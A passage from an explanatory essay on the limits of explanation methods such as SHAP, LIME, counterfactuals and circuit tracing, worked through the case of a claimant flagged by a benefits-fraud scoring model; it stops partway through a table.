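The office could also write that it would not have referred her if she had lived at her address for 47 days longer. That would be just as true, but it would give her nothing to dispute. There is no natural way to compare 47 days with a month's wages, so which change is closer to her real record depends on how the office compares them. Wachter and colleagues do not prescribe a method, but they recommend offering several different counterfactuals, chosen partly for what the person can change.

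A counterfactual shows what a specific change would do to the decision. It leaves out other changes that would have had the same effect, and it doesn't show whether the recorded facts are correct. It also describes only how the model responds, not how changing one fact would affect others in the world. If her employer filed June's wages, the fields for hours worked and tax paid might change too, and the model might respond to those. Wachter and colleagues state that their method needs no knowledge of such causal links. This matters little to someone disputing a record, provided that the office makes every correction that follows from the first one, but it could make the counterfactual wrong as advice for someone deciding whether to take on more hours.

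### What an attribution cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that misreadings like the one in the table can occur with any attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference between the person's score and the average score. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate curve for each input, each input's attribution depends only on its own curve. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties.

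If a model has only one input, such as the number of days at an address, completeness requires the attribution to equal the claimant's score minus the average score. From an attribution of +0.20, she learns that she scored 0.20 above average, but not whether a few more days at the address would have raised or lowered her score. Two models can give her the same score and have the same average, even if a few more days would raise her score in one and lower it in the other.

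The theorem extends this to many inputs. It assumes that the input can vary over a range around the person's value, and that the comparison population includes values outside that range. It also assumes that the model comes from a family flexible enough to behave in any given way near the person and to follow a few connected straight lines elsewhere, as neural networks of reasonable size can. Under these assumptions, someone who sees only the attribution and has to choose between two accounts of the model's behaviour near that person cannot be sure of doing better than guessing at random. The guaranteed rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers add up to at most 1. The proof changes the model's behaviour far from the person, which can produce any attribution without altering how the model treats people like her.

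This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on an actual model, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval. They tested how well attributions predicted whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but in many cases they also failed.

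The theorem does not apply to some benefits models, such as a points table with straight-line effects, or to inputs with only two possible values, such as whether someone missed an appointment. It also does not strictly apply to boosted trees, because their scores move in steps rather than along connected lines. But many small steps can imitate a line very closely, so this exception offers little reassurance.

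The paper's alternative is to test the model directly by running it many times. Suppose the office wants to know whether a 5 percent change in an input can move the output by at least 1 percent, and knows that the output never changes faster than the input. By the paper's formula, five random trials would detect such an effect 92 percent of the time, with no false positives. Testing ten inputs together takes about 20,000 trials, and the number grows exponentially with each added input. Nobody could test all 300 inputs together this way, but an office seldom needs to.

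With boosted trees, an institution can go further and compute exactly how one input affects a person's score. Rotterdam's model contained at most 4,500 questions, so the score could change at no more than 4,500 points along any one input. With 4,501 runs, the city could have learned how that input affected one recipient's score with her other facts held fixed. The office could send her this result for the number of days at her address, so there is little reason to send her a Shapley value instead.

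### Tests of faithfulness

For most models, there is no list of true reasons to check an explanation against, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (2026) takes a common approach, hiding the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measuring how far the prediction moves. If the prediction hardly moves, the explanation has probably picked the wrong inputs.

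How closely explanations match the model varies a great deal between datasets. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) scores how well an explanation's ranking of inputs fits the model's behaviour, with random rankings averaging about 0 and a perfect one getting 1. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 for models of Californian house prices, but they scored 0.29 and 0.31 for models of wine quality. An office therefore can't take a good result on someone else's data as evidence about the explanations in its own letters.

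*Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) compared LIME, a version of SHAP, and a method that removes inputs one at a time. LIME was the most robust of the three but had low faithfulness. An office that checked only whether similar claimants got similar letters might well mistake that robustness for accuracy and choose LIME.

Explanation methods can be tested more directly when the model itself is readable. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained models on a US health survey to recognise which of 442,067 people had had a heart attack. One was a "glass-box" model, which adds up curves for single inputs and for pairs of inputs, so they could read off exactly how important each input was overall and score SHAP and LIME against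 that. This tests importance across the whole population, and explaining one person's score may be easier or harder.

The glass-box model was also about as accurate as the best of the ten models. It scored 0.843 and the best scored 0.844, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. These results may not carry over to benefit fraud, which differs from heart attacks and even more from house prices and wine. But an office should at least check whether a readable model does as well on its own data before it pays for software to explain an unreadable one.

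### Who chooses the explanation

The office could have chosen to tell the claimant about either the missing wages or the 47 days, and either explanation would have been honest. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that this discretion makes such explanations unsuitable for disputes. They distinguish disputes from cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, where everyone wants the most informative explanation. In an adversarial setting, such as a bank explaining a refusal to a customer who may challenge it, the party supplying the explanation has reason to prefer one that nobody can contest.

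The party supplying an explanation usually chooses the method, its settings, the comparison population and the model itself. Each choice can change the explanation, and many combinations are defensible. The supplier can therefore change the explanation without lying or breaking any rule, and an outsider who objects has no correct explanation to compare it with.

Bordt and colleagues go further and argue that a complicated model has no unique true reason for its output. They are right about explanations that divide credit among the inputs. Flip sets (facts whose change would reverse the decision) and fixing sets (facts that are enough to settle it) are better defined, but a claimant may have many of them, and the office still chooses which to mention. The office could limit this discretion by publishing its method and settings before it scored anyone, or by listing every single-fact change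 that would have reversed the decision.

They advise court-appointed experts and regulators who can run the model to ignore the explanation and test the model for the problem at issue, such as discrimination, because checking whether an explanation fits the model also requires running it. Bilodeau and colleagues also argue for querying the model directly, but for different reasons. This advice is less helpful to the claimant, who has no access to the model and may have nobody to run it for her.

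### From an explanation to a reversal

Even if the claimant gets an honest explanation and finds it absurd, she can conclude surprisingly little from that, according to *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026).

The letter about the 47 days tells her that someone with the same record but 200 days at her address would not have been referred. She may reasonably insist that the office should treat two such similar people alike. If she is right, the model is wrong about one of them, but it could be the other person, whom the office should then investigate as well. LIME helps her even less. If its table gives a higher score to people with higher wages, and she is sure that higher wages should lower the score, then the model's estimates are wrong for some cases similar to hers, provided the table fits well enough. Its estimate for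 her could still be correct. Freiesleben and colleagues prove results of this kind for counterfactuals, for LIME and for Anchors, a method that looks for facts that nearly always preserve the decision. Since most models make some errors, showing that there is one in a similar case doesn't give the office a reason to reverse this decision.

They then identify three kinds of evidence that should persuade an institution by its own standards. One is disagreement among equally good models. If the office trained ten models the same way, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting point, and three of them would not refer her, then at least three of the ten must be wrong about her, whichever answer is right. Unless the office has reason to trust its own model more than the others, it must accept at least a 30 percent chance that its model is wrong about her.

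The second kind is an incorrect input. If the claimant proves she earned wages in June, and the model no longer refers her once the office enters them, the office can keep the referral only by doubting its own model. The third kind is evidence that the model never considered, such as a letter from her employer admitting the late filing. The model may have made the best use of its 300 inputs and still reached a conclusion that no longer holds once someone reads the letter.

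Freiesleben and colleagues want people to be able to see the data recorded about them, try a limited number of alternative values in the model, learn how much comparable models disagree, and submit further evidence. They are right that explanations don't replace any of this, but a claimant can still use a counterfactual that mentions June's wages to decide which of 300 fields to check first.

### The defence from medicine

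*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) is the most sustained defence of these methods. It responds to critics who call them "fool's gold" because they only approximate the model. The critics cite experiments in which explanation methods produced reassuring pictures for untrained models, and others in which explanations made people rely too much on a computer's advice.

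Hatherley and colleagues accept that the match is imperfect, but deny that this makes the explanations useless. They observe that doctors often can't describe the process that led them to a diagnosis, but patients still rely on their explanations. Science also uses many idealised models that are literally false but improve understanding. In one experiment they cite, explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its inputs changed, which is a practical kind of understanding whether or not the explanation matches the computation.

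The best evidence for post-hoc explanation methods comes from radiology. Senoner and colleagues (2024) gave radiologists an AI system for finding lung lesions on X-rays. Those who also saw which parts of the image had influenced the system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate than those who saw only its prediction. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong.

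Hatherley and colleagues argue that explanations can also help a doctor justify a decision if the hospital adds information about how the system was designed, what data it learned from and where it tends to fail. Human explanations also suffer from bias and overconfidence, and there are ways to limit both. For example, software can make doctors record their own judgement before it shows them the system's, or it can show several explanations instead of one. Hatherley and colleagues present all this as one tool among several and say it won't solve opacity alone.

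Much of this also applies to officials who review flagged claimants before any letter goes out. Like the radiologist, they want to know which flags are mistaken and can check for themselves. If LIME points to the wage field, an official can open the tax record, see that the employer filed late and take the claimant off the list. Even if LIME points to the wrong field for many claimants, the official loses a few minutes on each, and some people avoid an investigation they should never have faced. The office would still have to test whether explanations help its staff make better decisions, as Senoner and colleagues did. This would be harder for the office than for a hospital, because it rarely learns the truth about people it chose not to investigate.

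The defence is much weaker when the explanation goes to the claimant. A doctor and a patient both want the right diagnosis, whereas the office may want to defend its referral. The office also has less excuse than a doctor for offering an approximation. People accept a doctor's imperfect account partly because nobody can rerun the doctor's thinking with one symptom removed, but the office can rerun its model with one fact changed.

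Hatherley and colleagues also note that a good justification need not match the real reason for a decision. In their example, a manager turns down a proposal for lack of money, when the real worry is what it would do to the manager's own job. Lack of money is still a good reason to say no. They concede, however, that the manager would say no even if the money turned up. Courts have their own objections to reasons invented afterwards, but the claimant's is more immediate, because she would correct the fact named in her letter and the office would refer her again.

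## Correlated inputs and the division of credit between them

Naming one fact in a letter is riskier still when another field in the file records nearly the same thing. The claimant's hours change from week to week, and so does her pay. Suppose the office's 300 inputs include one for how much a person's monthly hours vary and another for how much their monthly pay varies. People who are high on one are usually high on the other, so the two inputs are correlated. An official who has to say how much each contributed to the claimant's score faces two problems. First, even for a fixed model, the answer depends on what "contributed" means. Second, if a model relies mainly on one input, retraining might have produced an equally accurate model that relied on the other.

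### Two ways to divide the credit within one model

The problem is easiest to see with a model that ignores one of the inputs. Suppose the office standardises hours and pay, which means rescaling them so that the average claimant has 0 and the standard deviation is 1. Together they follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a correlation of 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect match. The claimant has 2 on both, so her work is more irregular than that of about 98 percent of claimants. The model simply uses hours as the score:

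f(hours, pay) = hours

She scores 2 and the average claimant scores 0. Shapley values divide this difference between the two inputs, hours and pay. Because the inputs are correlated, the division depends on how the program fills in an input it has not yet revealed.

Interventional attribution fills in a missing input with values drawn from all claimants, regardless of which of her inputs the program has already revealed. Revealing her pay leaves the expected score at 0, because the values filled in for hours still average 0. Revealing her hours moves it to 2. Each input changes the score by the same amount whichever is revealed first, so hours get a credit of 2 and pay gets 0.

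Conditional attribution fills in a missing input using only claimants who match the values already revealed. Claimants with 2 for pay average 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for hours. If the program reveals pay first, the expected score rises by 1.8, and hours add the remaining 0.2. If it reveals hours first, the score rises by 2 and pay adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders credits hours with 1.1 and pay with 0.9, although the model never reads the pay field.

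In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two definitions agree only when the inputs are independent. Both give correct answers to different questions. The interventional answer describes how her score changes when someone changes an entry in her file. The conditional answer describes how much a well-informed outsider would learn about her score from each fact. For example, someone who knew only that her pay was irregular would be right to guess that her score was high.

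Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that only the interventional answer describes the model. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output and distinguish them from the facts they represent. The claimant's irregular hours may well cause irregular pay, but changing the pay field does not change the hours field. In their simplest example, two yes-or-no inputs always agree and the model uses only the first. Conditional attribution gives half the credit to the second, which they regard as a plain mistake.

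Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, take the opposite view. When only some of a person's inputs are known, they want the program to make the best prediction it can from those, using their correlations with the missing ones. They compared the two approaches on a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 inputs, such as the average and maximum of a customer's account balances. For one customer, conditioning on the known inputs made one group of inputs the largest factor raising the predicted risk. The standard program, which treats inputs as independent, made the same group the largest factor lowering it. A bank could therefore give this customer either explanation without changing the model.

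Both papers report experiments in which their own approach is more accurate, but these can't settle the dispute because each measures accuracy against the definition it is meant to support. Janzing and colleagues use linear models and count an attribution as correct if it equals the input's coefficient times its distance from the average, which is the interventional answer. Aas and colleagues measure accuracy against conditional Shapley values.

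For a claimant who wants to dispute her record, Janzing and colleagues have the better argument. If she proves that the pay figure is wrong, the office will correct it and the model will return the same score, so an explanation that credited pay with 0.9 would have led her to seek a useless correction. Conditioning is also hard with 300 inputs, because the program has to use, say, 150 of her facts to estimate the rest, and probably nobody else on file shares those 150.

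The interventional approach also has a weakness. It mixes one person's facts with other people's, so the model has to score combinations that rarely occur, such as very irregular hours with perfectly steady pay. Few training cases look like that, so the model's output for them may be close to arbitrary. This is a reason to distrust averages over such cases, but not to ignore them altogether, because a clerk who corrects the hours field and forgets the pay field creates such a combination, which the model will then score.

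An office cannot tell from the name SHAP which definition its software uses. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by conditioning, but their general-purpose program treats inputs as independent to save computation. Janzing and colleagues think this shortcut is the right approach, and mention that the SHAP program for tree models has since changed to match their view. An office that quotes SHAP values should therefore record which program and version produced them.

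### Equally good models that credit different inputs

So far the model has been fixed. Now suppose the outcome the office wants to predict is the average of hours and pay, plus random variation with a standard deviation of 1. A model that uses the average has a mean squared error of 1.00, while a model that uses only hours or only pay has an error of 1.05. The office might not notice that gap, and it matters less if chance plays a larger part in the outcome.

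| Model | Her score | Interventional credit (hours, pay) | Conditional credit (hours, pay) | Her score if the hours entry is corrected to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours only | 2 | 2, 0 | 1.1, 0.9 | 0 |
| Pay only | 2 | 0, 2 | 0.9, 1.1 | 2 |
| Average of both | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |

This is model multiplicity, where several models predict about equally well but differ in how they use the inputs or in what they decide for individuals. With a threshold of 1.5, all three models refer the claimant. If she then shows that her hours entry should have been 0, two of the models no longer refer her, but the third still does. Only the model that uses hours alone would refer someone with 2 for hours and 0.8 for pay.

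Conditional credit varies much less between the models, because it largely reflects the correlation, which is the same for all. But hours still ranks first in one model and pay ranks first in another.

Chance can decide which of these models an office ends up with. Engineers often train each tree in a boosted model on a random sample of the cases. If the first tree happens to use hours, it removes much of the error that pay could also have explained, so later trees gain less from using pay. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) derive from a simplified theory that the model should use the input it picked first about five times as often as the other when their correlation is 0.9. In their tests the imbalance was smaller, with a ratio between 1.3 and 2.5 depending on the depth of the trees.

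### A proof that no ranking can satisfy everyone

*The Attribution Impossibility* states this problem as a theorem about ranking inputs by importance. It sets three requirements for a ranking. A ranking is faithful if it puts one input above another whenever the model's attributions do. It is stable if it is the same for every model the training procedure might produce. It is complete if it ranks every pair of inputs, with no ties.

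The theorem assumes that, for some pair of correlated inputs, say hours and pay, the training procedure can produce one model that gives more credit to hours and another that gives more credit to pay. A complete ranking has to put one input above the other. If it puts hours above pay, stability requires the same order for both models, so the ranking is not faithful to the second. If it puts pay above hours, it is not faithful to the first. No ranking can therefore be faithful, stable and complete.

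Caraker and colleagues checked the proof, along with about 300 related theorems, in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. The central result assumes only that the two models exist. Elsewhere in the paper, the checking exposed two contradictions in their original assumptions about boosted trees. The theorem concerns importance across all cases, but the same reasoning works for one person's attributions, as the table shows.

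The practical importance of the proof depends largely on how often real training produces such pairs of models. Caraker and colleagues tested this by training 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public datasets, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made in training). They examined every pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5. In 52 of the datasets, or 68 percent, at least one pair was unstable, meaning that more than a tenth of the models ranked the two inputs in the opposite order from the rest. Among datasets with 20 or more inputs, the share was 93 percent.

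A dataset counts if it has even one unstable pair, so these figures don't mean that most rankings are unreliable. In a breast cancer dataset the paper examines more closely, 23 percent of pairs were unstable when the training and test cases stayed the same. Most of the datasets come from a benchmark collection, and an agency's data may differ. Still, an office with 300 inputs should expect to find some unstable pairs.

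The paper's main example is a lender whose model uses income and the ratio of debt to income. It describes which of the two ranks as the main reason for a refusal as a coin flip that depends on the random seed. That is the worst case, in which both inputs matter equally. When Caraker and colleagues built artificial credit data with these two inputs, the inputs swapped places in the ranking only 8 percent of the time, despite a correlation of 0.99. Their simulation of loan applications with five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, gave a more worrying result. Across the 25 models they trained, the top reason varied for 43 percent of the 6,602 refused applicants.

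Rankings are stable when one input's effect is clearly larger. In tests with a correlation of 0.7, two inputs with equal effects swapped places about half the time, but they never swapped when their effects were 1.1 and 0.9. In real data from the lender Lending Club, age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much and every model ranked it first. It is unclear how large the difference must be at higher correlations. With a correlation of 0.9 and effects of 1.1 and 0.9, the order swapped 48 percent of the time in one of the paper's experiments and never in another.

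### What a decisive factor means to the claimant

Suppose the office tells the claimant that irregular hours were the decisive factor, meaning that the model would not have referred her with a lower figure in that field. This is a statement about the model that scored her, and the office can confirm it by running that model once more with a lower figure. It remains true even if other models the office might have trained would have treated her differently. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed model gives a reproducible ranking. Of their three requirements, the office can most easily give up stability here, because the claimant asked about the model that decided her case.

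If "decisive" means only that hours had the highest attribution, she should trust it much less. The office may have used conditional attribution, which can credit a field the model never uses. Even with interventional attribution, the office can't infer that irregular hours are a better sign of fraud than irregular pay, since a different random seed might have reversed their order. If the office cited that order to justify its choice of inputs to a court or a city council, it would be presenting a partly random result as a finding about claimants.

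Unstable credit does not show that the referral was wrong, however. All three models in the table give her the same score and differ only in how they divide the credit for it. Following Freiesleben and colleagues, she would do better to ask the office how many equally good models would not have referred her than how many would have ranked hours first.

### Inputs that stand in for a protected characteristic

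The law forbids many institutions from discriminating by protected characteristics such as sex or ethnic origin. An office can leave ethnic origin out of its model and still in effect score people by it if another input, called a proxy, carries much of the same information. Rotterdam's field for a recipient's language could easily have been a proxy for ethnic origin.

Conditional attribution is more useful in an audit than in a letter to a claimant. Suppose that the second input in the hours-only model is a protected characteristic instead of pay, with the same correlation with hours. Interventional attribution gives it 0, which is correct because the formula doesn't use it, but could reassure an auditor who ought to be worried. Conditional attribution gives it 0.9, a sign that the scores follow the characteristic closely. The office might still be justified in using hours, but it would have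 to show that they predict fraud for reasons unrelated to the characteristic.

An auditor might instead rank the inputs and check whether a suspected proxy comes near the top. Caraker and colleagues prove that this can fail when the proxy and a harmless input are correlated and about equally important, because a ranking from a single model will then put the proxy higher about half the time. They describe a lending model in which postcode, a possible proxy for race, comes third after one training run and eighth after another. Their conclusion is too strong when they say that the auditor's finding depends on the random seed and not on how far the model relies on the protected characteristic. Different seeds produce different models, and one may use postcode more than another, so an auditor who examines the model in use can be right about that model.

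The ranking may also matter little to the people affected. Suppose members of a minority average one point higher than everyone else on both hours and pay. All three models in the table then score them one point higher on average, even though the models divide the credit differently. An auditor can find this gap by comparing scores between groups. Comparing how often each group is wrongly flagged is better still, and that comparison exposed the problem affecting women in Amsterdam's pilot. The auditor needs to know who belongs to which group and which flags were mistaken, but does not need to divide any credit. Attribution becomes useful afterwards, when the office wants to decide which inputs to examine first.

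### Grouping, averaging and removing inputs

Aas and colleagues suggest grouping correlated inputs and reporting each group's total. In the table, hours and pay together get 2 for every model under both definitions, so the office could truthfully tell the claimant that irregular work added 2 to her score. Grouping works less well when the groups are correlated with each other. The mortgage customer's contradictory explanations were already group totals. The claimant also can't tell from a total which entry to correct, and she couldn't see a possible proxy if postcode were grouped with income.

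Caraker and colleagues prefer to train about 25 models with different seeds and average each input's importance across them. Two interchangeable inputs get roughly equal averages, and the office reports a tie. For the three models in the table, the average is 1 for hours and 1 for pay. But if the office uses the hours-only model, reporting this average would wrongly imply that pay contributed as much as hours to her result, when correcting her pay would not change that result. Caraker and colleagues say that their method explains what a type of model tends to learn. For questions about one particular model, they recommend giving that model's own values with a warning that those values are unstable.

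Averaging can also take more models than the paper suggests. According to its summary, 25 models will bring the rate of swaps below 1 percent, but in the breast cancer data, two measurements with a correlation of 0.98 still swapped places 30 percent of the time with that many.

The office could remove the mismatch by scoring every claimant with the mean of 25 models. The average of the models' Shapley values for a claimant would then exactly equal the Shapley values of the combined model used to decide her case. Her result would also depend less on one random seed. But the combined model would have 25 times as many trees, and the more trees a model has, the harder it is to compute which of her facts were enough to settle the decision.

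Removing redundant inputs before training prevents the problem. If the office drops pay, hours get all the credit under either definition, with any seed. Caraker and colleagues object that this changes the model's predictions and may discard useful information. In the example, the error rises from 1.00 to 1.05, and the office can measure the increase on its own data before it decides. A mistake in the hours field also changes the score more once pay is gone. A mistake of 2 moves the score by 1 in the model that averages hours and pay, but by 2 in the hours-only model.

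Dropping an input doesn't solve the problem of a proxy. If hours track ethnic origin and the office removes them, a new model can use pay instead and produce nearly the same scores, so the office would have to compare groups again after retraining. But for ordinary duplicates, removal is the best of the three remedies when the loss of accuracy is small. Somebody at the office has to choose between hours and pay and record the reason before the model scores anyone. The claimant can later challenge that choice, which she couldn't do if it had depended on a random seed.

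## Tracing the computation inside a neural network

An office can drop a redundant input only if its inputs are separate columns. Suppose the benefits office replaces its scoring model with a language model that takes a claimant's whole file, including letters and caseworkers' notes, and outputs "refer" or "do not refer". For the claimant, the output is "refer". An official can still delete a sentence from her file and run the model again. But the model might have inferred from her surname and spelling that she was born abroad, and no single passage in the file contains that inference. To find out whether it did, and whether this affected the output, someone has to examine the model's internal computation.

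Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out what algorithm a trained network follows and which parts of the network carry it out.

### Overwriting the numbers inside

When a network processes a file, each unit produces a number, called its activation. Researchers find out which activations matter by overwriting them. For example, they might change only the surname in a copy of the claimant's file, run the model on the copy, and store all the activations. Suppose the output for the copy is "do not refer". They then run the model on the original file, but overwrite the activations in one part of the network with those from the copy. If the output moves towards "do not refer", that part carried information about the surname that affected the decision. If the output stays the same, the part may have been irrelevant, or another part may have carried the same information.

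Researchers can also ablate a part of the network, which means setting its activations to zero, or to their average over many texts, to see what the network does without that part.

Testing every connection separately would take too many runs, so common methods estimate each connection's effect from how steeply the output changes with it. They keep the connections with the largest effects, which form a circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a part of the network that contains at least one path from input to output. To test a circuit, researchers switch off the rest of the network and measure the circuit's error, which is the share of test cases on which its answer differs from the full network's. They can also switch off the circuit to see whether the rest of the network can still do the task.

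The circuit researchers find depends on the examples they use. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) scores how well circuits reproduce a model's behaviour, and a score near 1 is good. In a model with 8 billion parameters, a circuit found from arithmetic problems scored 0.92 on arithmetic and −0.17 on a different task. A circuit found from an equal mix of the two tasks scored 0.92 and 0.70. A good score therefore doesn't show whether a circuit is one mechanism or several merged. If the office searched for a circuit using a thousand past referrals, it might find a blend of several routes to a referral, only one of which applied to the claimant.

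### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes how a model produced one word of output from one text, so it comes closer to retracing a single decision. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic set out the method in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025).

Single units in a language model are hard to interpret because most respond to many unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, called a transcoder, to stand in for the layers that process each word. (A language model also has attention layers, which move information between words.) The transcoder's units are called features. There are a great many of them, but training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any given word. It does so by minimising

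reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features

The reconstruction error measures how far the transcoder's output is from that of the layers it replaces, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Because so few features are active at once, many correspond to something a person can name, such as the state of Texas. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, had 30 million features, of which an average of about 235 were active for each word or part of a word.

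When the researchers put their best transcoder into an 18-layer test model as a stand-in, the model's most likely next word stayed the same for only about half of the test prompts. To close the gap for a particular text, they add a correction wherever the transcoder is wrong and copy the behaviour of the attention layers from the original run. The patched model then matches the original exactly on that text. The corrections guarantee this match, so it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

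The researchers then draw the graph. Its nodes are the words of the text, the active features, the corrections and the possible outputs. An arrow from feature s to feature t has the strength

activation of s × weight from s to t

and the total input to t is the sum of the arrows that lead into it. Even a short text can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained. Finally, the researchers read texts that activate each remaining feature, give it a label, and group features that play the same role.

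In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. It answered "Austin", and their graph of the computation had a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. To check this path, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features instead, and the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also had a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

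An office that could trace its own model this way would have a good way to check whether the claimant's surname affected the output. An official could look for features related to foreign birth on the paths to "refer", suppress them, and see whether the answer changed.

The graph still describes a stand-in for the original model, like the small decision tree an office might train to imitate its model. The graph is more trustworthy than the tree because researchers can test its paths by intervening in the original. Ameisen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the effect of switching off the first feature in the original model. The patched model predicted the effects of such changes reasonably well one layer later, but much less well after many layers.

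### How often tracing succeeds

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The quarter is their own rough estimate, based on a method they developed and prompts they chose. Haiku came out in October 2024, and the rate could be quite different for the much larger models now in use.

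One common cause of failure is that the method copies the attention layers' behaviour, so it can't explain why the model drew on one part of a text and not another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered three dates. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active on text following "(b)", but it didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct. The graph of a model that has to choose between "refer" and "do not refer" might have the same gap, which would be a serious problem for the office. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, have since extended the graphs to cover attention.

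Corrections are also a problem because nobody can interpret them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a deliberately garbled request to write malware, almost every node on the garbled words was a correction, and they could not trace why the model refused. Case notes full of abbreviations might have a similar effect. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, although an answer can depend on a feature staying inactive. The claimant might have been referred because nothing in her file activated a feature for employers who file late.

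Building graphs now takes less work. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) had a language model group the features. On prompts like the one about Dallas, it found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 cases. They also annotated 1,000 graphs of Wikipedia text automatically. An office could make graphs for popular models whose parameters anyone can download, using the free software described in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

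The 97 percent figure cannot replace the quarter figure, because it measures how well a program labels graphs for a simple kind of question on which the method already worked. An official with an unfamiliar file would not know what intermediate step to expect. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) proposes a more demanding test for automated labelling. The test uses small networks that researchers trained to follow known programs, so an AI agent's account of each part can be marked right or wrong.

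### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Suppose a tiny network receives two yes-or-no inputs: whether the tax authority has a record of wages for June, and whether the claimant declared any. It refers the claimant if exactly one answer is yes, a function computer scientists call XOR.

The network could check whether at least one source reports wages and then exclude cases where both do. Or it could detect wages that are on record but undeclared, separately detect wages that are declared but not on record, and refer anyone who meets either condition. Both methods refer the same people, so they have the same flip sets and fixing sets. But only the second contains a detector for undeclared wages, which the office might present to a court as proof that its model looks for fraud.

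Méloux and colleagues studied whether researchers' usual tests can tell such explanations apart. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that passes the agreed test. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR. The network was small enough for a program to try every possible circuit, and 85 of them reproduced its answers perfectly. For each of the 85, the program looked for ways to read the units as logical steps, such as "and" or "or", that were consistent with their activations. It found an average of 536 per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

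They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for places where each might be running. A match counted as perfect only if changing an intermediate value in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. If the two algorithms had been the two methods in the wages example, one expert could have shown that the network contains a detector for undeclared wages, and another could have used the same test to show that it works differently.

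Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, even though they counted only the sparser circuits. None of their networks had exactly one explanation, and choosing the simplest did not narrow the options to one.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are very different from these toy networks. In their results, networks that had to learn several functions at once had fewer explanations, which gives some reason for hope because language models learn many things. But the number of explanations stopped falling noticeably after four functions, when it was still well above one. They reasonably conclude that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why it would.

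### Two analysts and one file

When several explanations are possible, a researcher can publish one and let others dispute it. The choice matters more when an institution or its supplier submits an explanation to a regulator, as might happen under the EU AI Act's documentation duties. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would submit the same explanation.

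Mahale studied GPT-2 small, an early language model, on one task: completing sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. To find the circuit behind this behaviour, an analyst has to decide how to remove activations, how to measure the effect and how large the circuit may be, among other things. Mahale took every option from published software and combined them into 15,840 settings, after excluding one search method that crashed. More than half of the settings yielded no circuit that met the size rule, leaving 7,561 circuits. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of whether the behaviour came mainly from early, middle or late layers, and whether few or many parts contributed.

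Two settings chosen at random led to different statements 73.2 percent of the time. The most common statement, from 41 percent of the settings, attributed the behaviour to many parts, mainly in the early layers. The next most common, from 28 percent, attributed it to a few parts, mainly in the late layers. The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their connections.

| What Mahale held constant | Pairs of statements that differ |
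|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| How analysts measure the effect | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with statements naming only the layers | 27.1% |
| The same, with randomly drawn circuits | 38.2% |

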